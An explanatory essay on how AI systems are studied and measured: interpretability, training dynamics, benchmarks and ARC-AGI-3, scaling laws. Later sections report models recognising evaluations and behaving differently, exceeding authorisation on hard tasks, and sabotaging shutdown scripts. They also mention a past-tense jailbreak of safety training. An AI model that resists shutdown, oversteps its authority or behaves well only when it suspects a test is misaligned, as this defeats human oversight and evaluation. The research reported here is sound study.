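Some methods produce convincing results even on networks that have learned nothing. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) cites work showing that sparse autoencoders find plausible features in networks with random weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, also look plausible on such networks. One likely reason for the sparse autoencoder result is that the text itself has patterns. Words about cooking tend to occur together, and some of that pattern can survive a pass through random weights, so a "cooking feature" may reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

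Researchers can guard against this by running the same method on an untrained network for comparison. Interventions also help. In the spider experiment, swapping concepts changed one sensible answer into another. A network with random weights gives no sensible answers, so this criticism applies much less to that experiment than to a list of features that merely look meaningful.

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests from a model's activations, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda of the addition study, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposed putting less effort into fully reverse-engineering networks and more into practical safety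 problems on which researchers can measure progress.

This change of direction is significant because it came from people who had produced one of the field's clearest successes. But a tool that is poor at detecting harmful requests can still help researchers discover something unexpected. Researchers can fit a probe to detect harmful requests because they already know what to label, but they can't label examples of concepts they don't yet know a model uses.

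Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a complex system's behaviour comes from the interactions of a great many parts, so people should not expect to reduce it to a mechanism simple enough to understand. A large model can take up a terabyte, and they doubted that anyone could compress that into a short explanation without losing much of what matters. Meteorologists predict storms without following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended that researchers similarly start from large-scale patterns in the activations and work downwards only where necessary.

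Weaver would have called this a problem of organised complexity, and the evidence so far mostly supports sceptics of complete explanations. Nobody has explained a large language model as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained their small network. Biderman and colleagues report that when researchers compared language models at different sizes and stages of training, the general mechanisms stayed much the same but the neurons involved kept changing. An account that depends on one neuron in one layer is therefore likely to describe an incidental feature of that network.

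But this argument is about which parts to study, and it doesn't show that studying parts is hopeless. The directions Gurnee and colleagues used are patterns spread over many neurons, so their work is already close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. A partial explanation can also make correct predictions, as Manabe and Wetherald's model of a single column of air did. The comparable test for a language model is whether a simplified explanation predicts what will happen on new inputs and under new interventions. Current explanations pass this test for some prompts but fail it for many others.

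### Studying training as it happens

Biderman and colleagues think most of this research is about the wrong thing. They argue that a science of AI should ask why a network developed a behaviour, and that a finished network is only one snapshot of its training. An explanation of training could apply to every network trained in a similar way, rather than to just one set of weights. Most researchers therefore study a single network without knowing how typical it is of what they want to understand.

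The addition network shows what a finished product can hide. Its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, which looks like a sudden discovery. Nanda and colleagues went back through training with two special measurements. One was the network's error when they kept only its five frequencies, and the other was its error when they removed those frequencies. Together these revealed three stages:

| Passes through the training data | What changed inside the network | Performance on new pairs |
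|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular method gradually developed | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded away | Improved suddenly |

The network had therefore built most of the general method before its test results improved. Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, drove the network towards the circular method because that method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers. Networks trained without weight decay or anything similar never learned to add new pairs.

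However, these measurements required knowing the final mechanism, and they could not predict when the improvement would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how the frequencies first emerge from random weights. It proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies features that the starting weights happen to favour.

Studying training can also expose misleading explanations. In some image networks, individual neurons respond to only one class of object, so they seemed like natural units for explaining the whole network. Biderman and colleagues describe later work showing that such neurons damaged performance and were left over from an early stage of training. In another study they cite, researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of grammatical structure shortly before their grammar improves. By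 changing when this representation appeared, the researchers confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

Biderman and colleagues suggest judging progress by whether researchers can first predict a property of a network before training ends, then correct training that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. So far, researchers routinely predict only a network's overall error, using scaling laws. Even success at all three would not prove understanding, since someone might find a working recipe by trial and error.

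This kind of research needs checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved throughout training, and a record of the training data in the order the network received it. It also needs many runs that differ in random start, data or size. Biderman and colleagues describe a study that trained hundreds of small models to find out which internal patterns went with which behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

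Some AI researchers reply that engineering has done very well without such a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept this, but say that fixes made after training often fail in new situations. For example, people have got round safety training by putting a forbidden question in the past tense. Others think networks are too complicated, or training too random, for a theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes. The comparison with thermodynamics is only partly reassuring, because thermodynamics deals with what Weaver called disorganised complexity. A third objection is that safety problems are too urgent to wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary and want research on training to go on alongside them.

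Cost is a harder problem, because a developer may train its largest model only once and so have no similar models to compare it with. Most controlled experiments on training therefore use small networks, and researchers need separate evidence that the results also hold for large ones.

### Who can do these experiments

A company that develops a model has the weights, the training data and any checkpoints it kept, and can train variants if it is willing to pay for them. People who use Claude through Anthropic's service receive only its text, so they can't repeat the spider experiment on the same models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the views of invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired the work. Such comments can expose weak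 reasoning, but they can't replace independent replication.

Outsiders mostly work on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Access to the weights is enough for ablation, patching and steering. For instance, *J-Space*, an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of Gurnee and colleagues' method on an open model. Such work can show that a method works on other models, but it doesn't check the particular results for Claude.

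Researchers who study training need a model's data and checkpoints as well as its weights, but many developers release only the weights. Pythia's developers published the data and checkpoints too for this family of language models, which Biderman helped create. University researchers can also train modest networks from scratch. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs on eight high-end processors, which took days according to Liu and colleagues. But nobody outside the largest companies can retrain a leading language model even once, so outsiders cannot check most claims about how training shaped it.

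## General ability in AI systems: what tests measure

People can test an AI system without seeing inside it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, and these scores are the main evidence that one system has more general ability than another.

A score records only what a system did on particular tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. How well a score of 90 per cent reflects a model's ability to reason depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure.

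A test score can overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly a thousand new problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models scored about the same on both.

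Faulty questions can also distort scores. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, contained errors. If all of these had the wrong answer marked as correct, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5 per cent. A higher score would then suggest that the model had learned the mistakes.

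A task can also require skills other than the ability it is meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, so a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because of a misplaced bracket.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for new language model benchmarks. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445.

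About 78 per cent of the 445 papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. At least 27 per cent of the papers used some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

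In the papers, 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model gets 80 per cent on a test of 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so another model that scores 83 per cent may be no better.

Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. One kind of evidence is that scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different ones (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

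The review's exact percentages are uncertain because they relied on judgement. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, and several of the tests that companies now quote are newer.

### ARC-AGI-3 and efficiency at learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or build the solution in. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is the average over many tasks of

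generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are what its makers built in, and experience is what it has learned from. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed fewer priors and less experience is more intelligent. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so researchers can use the formula to guide test design but can't apply it directly to a system.

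Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third test, a collection of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work them out by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell and seeing what changes. The games contain no words or numbers, so knowing a particular language or culture doesn't help. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

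The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine lessons from earlier ones.

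Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two of the ten finished each one, and a typical person would score well below 100 per cent.

### Two scores on the same day

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Early in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The harness is the software that shows the model each grid and passes on its moves. A language model can use information from earlier moves only if the harness includes it in the model's input.

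The importance of memory had become clear in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 grids at one character per cell, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games.

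OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and the foundation doesn't accept results on the public games as a measure of progress. But changing the harness and not the model is a proper controlled comparison, and it shows that part of the original low score came from the harness. The foundation replied, according to The Decoder, that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

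For Astra, the foundation ran both kinds of harness on a set of games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The 62.7 per cent measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down, and is comparable with other models' scores in the same harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features OpenAI designed for Astra, so the 99.9 per cent measures the model and its memory system together. The two figures also come from different reasoning effort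 settings, and at maximum effort in both harnesses the gap is 36 points instead of 37.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including the site's own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness on the private games. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, still a very large improvement.

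Neither figure is obviously the true one. Human testers could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier, so in that respect testing with the adapter is closer to how the foundation tested people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI systems could solve the games.

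Newer models have since reached or approached the top of the scale. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The table gives one score per model without naming the harness, but its score for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, so these are probably adapter scores too. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models, though it still separates some that score alike on an easier test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, but 72.44 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness.

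### Whether a perfect score shows general ability

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might later see the model as marking the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

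The score also departs from Chollet's definition, because it counts the actions a system takes in a new game but leaves out everything the system learned beforehand. A developer could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then need little exploration in a new one. It would score high, although under Chollet's formula that experience should count against it.

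The foundation thinks that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one of the grid puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours the puzzles use, although the prompt showed only numbers and didn't mention the test. To make such preparation less useful, the foundation gave the private games in ARC-AGI-3 largely different mechanics from the public ones, so memorising the public games is unlikely to explain Astra's score. But outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't tell how much general practice with puzzle games contributed. People also bring experience to the test, since many have played video games for years.

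A low score can also have more than one explanation. The foundation argued that models were not limited by their ability to perceive the grid, because a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. The same harness left it at 0 on another. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception rather than planning determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If that is right for weaker systems, some of them may be failing because they can't make out the objects in a list of 4,096 numbers, and their low scores would be weak evidence that they learn slowly.

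### One scale for many tests

Rather than trust one test, researchers can combine many. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. When α(C − D) is 2, it is 88 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This allows comparisons between two models never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks, which is very useful because good models soon get nearly full marks on old tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

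Giving each model a single score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and they generally do. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found that scores on all the tests were positively correlated, with a strong general factor, much as Spearman had found with schoolboys. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension, and basic language modelling.

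As with people, a general factor doesn't show that one underlying ability causes the scores. A company with more money can also train a larger AI model on more legal text, computer code and mathematics, so all the scores rise together even if the skills are unrelated. Many openly available models are modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would.

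Unlike Spearman, researchers studying AI can train one model further on mathematics alone and see whether its scores in law or reading improve. If those scores don't improve, the general factor mostly reflects what developers choose to include in training. A result for one small model might not hold for others, but such experiments would be more informative than adding another thousand models to the correlations.

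### Scales for what a task demands

A single index can't predict which tasks a model will fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead measure what each task demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of a particular subject. On each scale, level 0 means the question makes no such demand, and 5 or more means an extreme one. A language model used the scales' written descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and the researchers then examined how 15 other language models had answered them.

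A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. A model might be at level 4 for knowledge of chemistry but only level 2 for keeping track of many details. Unlike a rank among other models, this profile doesn't change when a new model appears. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether a given model would answer it correctly. The program predicted better than the alternatives they tried, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

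The scales also help identify benchmarks that test something other than what their makers claim. Questions from a civil service examination were presented as a test of logical reasoning, but they also required specialist knowledge. The main weakness is that the 18 scales Zhou and colleagues chose may not be the right ones. An AI system also did most of the rating, so if it misjudges what makes a question hard, every profile will contain the same error.

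The three approaches measure different things, so they can rank the same models differently without any of them being wrong. Suppose one model has trained on nearly every kind of task people set, and another has trained on far fewer but learns new ones quickly. The first would have the higher score on Epoch's index and the better profile on the demand scales, while the second would be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The demand scales are the most useful for somebody choosing software to check contracts, because they can be applied to that particular task. Epoch's index is better for following the overall rate of progress. Chollet's definition is closest to what people usually mean by general intelligence, but it is the hardest to apply, because developers rarely publish their training data.

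### The case for a theory of measurement

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that the field needs a formal account of when test scores mean anything. In the theory of measurement it draws on, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations between the numbers match relations between the things. Measuring capability in this sense requires, among other things, that if system A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C.

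A single score for each model cannot always represent which models are more capable. Suppose three models rank A, B, C in mathematics, B, C, A in programming and C, A, B in law. If the more capable of two models is the one that does better on most tests, then A is more capable than B, B is more capable than C, and C is more capable than A. No three scores can be ordered that way. Averaging the test scores would produce an order, but it would depend on how much weight each test got.

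Even when models can be ranked, the distances between their scores may mean little. Going from 50 to 60 per cent on a benchmark may not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 95. Distances on Epoch's index are meaningful if its equation is roughly right. Perrier points out that engineers already have powerful methods for calculating risk, but these methods need quantities with known properties, such as meaningful distances between values. He also notes that AI systems change after they are measured and can behave very differently in new contexts, so a result may not stay true for long.

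This research programme has not yet produced a finished theory. It could show that a claim such as "twice as capable" has no clear meaning, but not what capability is.

### Burfoot's proposal for an observational science

In 2010, Daniel Burfoot proposed a more radical change on the web forum LessWrong. His *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry* blames the slow progress of AI on the field's philosophy of science. He thought researchers had copied the mathematics of physics without its "obsession with reality". Physics derives a great deal from a few laws through long chains of deduction, whereas human intelligence seemed to him to involve learning an enormous amount from observation and deducing only a little from it. He therefore expected AI to come to resemble botany or map-making, whose researchers go out and record what they find.

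Burfoot counted any computational tool that produces reliable predictions as a scientific theory. Botany qualifies, although it uses far fewer controlled experiments than physics, and so does what a child learns about doorknobs. To make such a science rigorous, he needed a way to compare theories, and he chose data compression. As he explained in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), researchers would turn each theory into a program that compresses a large collection of data, such as photographs or text, without losing anything. The best theory would be the one with the smallest total of

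length of the program + length of the compressed data

Counting the program's length stops anyone from winning by storing the data inside the program. With enough data, though, even a large and complicated program can save more space than it takes up.

Training a language model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. If the model gives the next word a probability p, an ideal code can record that word in −log₂ p bits, the binary digits in which computers store data. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so better predictions make shorter files.

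Later work supports much of this. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a standard audio format. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 language models and found a correlation of about 0.95 between how well a model compressed text and its average score on 12 benchmarks. Burfoot also expected that what a program learned by compressing raw data could be reused for particular tasks such as translation, which is roughly how developers now build language models.

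The results give less support to his scoring rule. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the data sets in that study were about one gigabyte. Once the length of the program counts, Chinchilla compresses those data sets very badly, because its weights alone are far larger than the data. It looks much more reasonable as a compressor of the several terabytes of text it was trained on. The link between compression and benchmark scores is also a correlation across models, and larger models trained on more text would probably do well on both.

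Good compression also does not show that a program has found the laws behind the data. Vafa and colleagues found no sign of Newton's law in their orbit network, although it would have compressed planets' positions very well. By Burfoot's definition, a language model is an excellent theory of text, but nobody can read it. Researchers who wanted to understand intelligence now have to study the model itself, largely through the controlled experiments that Burfoot expected AI research to need less.

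Burfoot had said that people decide what to do by inventing a plan, predicting its result and carrying it out if the predicted result looks good, and that all the "magic" is in the prediction. One commenter on the *Preface* replied that much of the difficulty is hidden in inventing the plan. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to choose which actions to try to learn the rules, and a science that only records what happens gives little idea of how to choose them.

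### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a plant, a language model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Across random pairs of one test and one real example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People scored 92 per cent.

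Whether a model recognises that it is being tested may not matter in a mathematics test, since recognising the test doesn't supply the answers. It matters much more in a test of behaviour, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test.

Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by intervening on the model's activations. According to its September 2025 report, the model's output included a remark that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The earlier good behaviour therefore depended partly on those patterns, although suppressing them may also have disturbed other things.

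By February 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had stopped an evaluation of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo thought its tests would provide little evidence about how well the model behaved without substantial further work. Counting such remarks is a rough measure of how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

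If a model can recognise a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be more careful, or it may be better at spotting this sort of test, and these results don't show which. Researchers could make the test harder to recognise, suppress the model's recognition of it, as Anthropic did, or look at records of ordinary use. Only the last option avoids a staged situation, but researchers then can't control what the model is asked to do.

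### The comparison with ape language

Some researchers test whether AI systems scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In one famous story, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

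The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to show that a chimpanzee could form sentences. Nim learned more than a hundred signs. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often repeating what his teacher had just signed, and that his longer sequences were longer mostly because he repeated signs. In 1979 Terrace concluded that Nim had not learned to make sentences, and funding for research on ape language soon disappeared.

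Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They say that it relies on striking anecdotes, has no agreed theory of what scheming is, and often lacks control conditions, so readers can't tell whether a model would have done the same thing for an innocent reason. Researchers also describe models in words such as "wants" and "pretends", which assume what the experiment is supposed to find out. Many of the researchers were already worried about AI risk, much as the apes' trainers were attached to their animals. Summerfield and colleagues want the research to be more careful, but they do not say that scheming is impossible or that nobody should study it.

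A dispute over whether AI models resist shutdown shows why controls matter. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down mid-task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model, which had been told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown came first, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then ran many more trials with clearer instructions. Several models still interfered with the shutdown, up to 97 per cent of the time, and small changes in wording had large effects. Confusion evidently explained some of the sabotage in the first experiment, but it couldn't explain all of the interference in the later ones.

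Researchers on scheming can reasonably defend their use of anecdotes. A safety researcher may only need to show that a model can do something dangerous, and one well-documented case is enough for that. A model that disables its own shutdown is a problem whether or not "scheming" is the right word for it. But one case can't show how often the behaviour occurs or what would prevent it, and developers need to know both.

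AI researchers can also add controls much more easily than Terrace could in the 1970s. He had only one chimpanzee, Nim, who grew older and remembered earlier sessions. Researchers can start a language model afresh a thousand times and change one sentence of its instructions. Missing controls are therefore harder to excuse now than they were then.

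## AI systems that do not exist yet: theory, stand-ins and extrapolation

Researchers can run controlled tests only on systems that exist. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is about systems more capable than any built so far. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared this to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Doctors could not collect data on the disease or test a drug on patients. He argued that alignment researchers can still borrow methods from science and engineering, but without most of the checks that usually make those methods reliable.

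*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) discusses two of the missing checks, direct access and safe repetition. Geologists and archaeologists also lack direct access to what they study, because it happened long ago, but they can examine the traces it left. Alignment researchers are worse off because future AI systems have left no traces. Engineers on the Apollo Moon missions dealt with exploding engines and warped metal by testing each part until it failed, fixing it and testing it again. People who lose control of a very powerful AI system may not get a second attempt.

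Part of this premise is out of date as of 2026. Researchers now have models that learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, sometimes interfere with their own shutdown and often recognise when they are being tested. Researchers can use current models to study directly questions such as why models interfere with shutdown. But nobody can yet study a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and a reassuring result from a current model is evidence about such a system only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Shimi's point about repetition also still holds, because researchers can recover from most failures in current experiments.

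Nora Ammann, who works on alignment, describes three ways to make progress without direct access to future AI systems. Researchers can experiment on present systems, assuming the results will carry over to more capable ones. They can reason about idealised agents, assuming future systems will come to resemble them. Or they can study intelligence in nature, assuming intelligent behaviour follows common principles whatever the system is made of.

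### Forecasting a large model from small ones

The most precise forecasts from present systems use scaling laws, equations that relate a network's error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. For a language model, the error is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss L falls as a power of the number of weights N:

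L ∝ N^−0.076

Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss would take roughly 10,000 times as many weights (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that fit a simple power law for computing power find an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power.

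The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Newer laws therefore include a floor, E:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers train many small models, varying the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D, and find the constants in the loss formula that best fit the results. They then put the N and D of a planned large model into the formula to predict its loss. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so they can also calculate which combination of N and D gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

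Extrapolation has already led to one expensive mistake. Kaplan's results implied that developers should use most of any extra computing power to make models bigger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, did better than Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained with the same computing power on a quarter of the data. Both groups had fitted smooth curves to real training runs. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how each group counted weights and adjusted its training settings.

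OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more successful forecast. The company fitted a scaling law with a floor on the loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the law to predict the model's final loss on code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups and too high for the easiest.

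OpenAI's forecasts were real tests because the company made them before it knew the results, as climate scientists did when they forecast warming that later occurred. But OpenAI chose what to forecast and what to publish. It also excluded problems that small models almost never solved, for which advance warning of a new ability would be most useful.

Small models are also harder to learn from than they look. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights. The results depended heavily on hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. About 8 per cent of settings came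 close to the best possible loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28 per cent for models with 134 million.

Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far from the data, mostly because small runs provide little evidence about the floor, the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. Consider the laws L = 1 + 2C^−0.1 and L = 2 + C^−0.2, which have floors of 1 and 2, where L is the loss and C is computing power in multiples of the smallest run. Both give a loss of 3 for the smallest run. For a run ten times larger, they give 2.59 and 2.63, a difference that noise could easily hide. For a run 10,000 times larger, they give 1.80 and 2.16.

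Lourie, Cho and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing two designs for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The designs differ in where the network rescales its activations. If each design had its own floor, the fitted laws implied that the older design would overtake the newer one at sizes beyond any the researchers had tested. If both had the same floor, the newer design stayed ahead. The extrapolation alone did not settle which design was better. The researchers preferred the newer one, as most developers do, partly because it was easier to tune.

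### From loss to abilities

People care more about whether a model can write a working program than about its loss. The two are closely related on average, but the relationship is much less regular for individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The pattern for a single task could also differ between studies. Performance on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved predictably in another, after small changes such as the number of answer choices.

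Trends can also reverse. OpenAI reported that earlier models did worse as they got larger on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was good without being swayed by how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

More flexible methods can reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard type of scaling law. But the network learned from the histories of publicly available models, so its success is weak evidence about a future system trained in a new way.

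### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation as examples. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, testing small models will not reveal them in advance.

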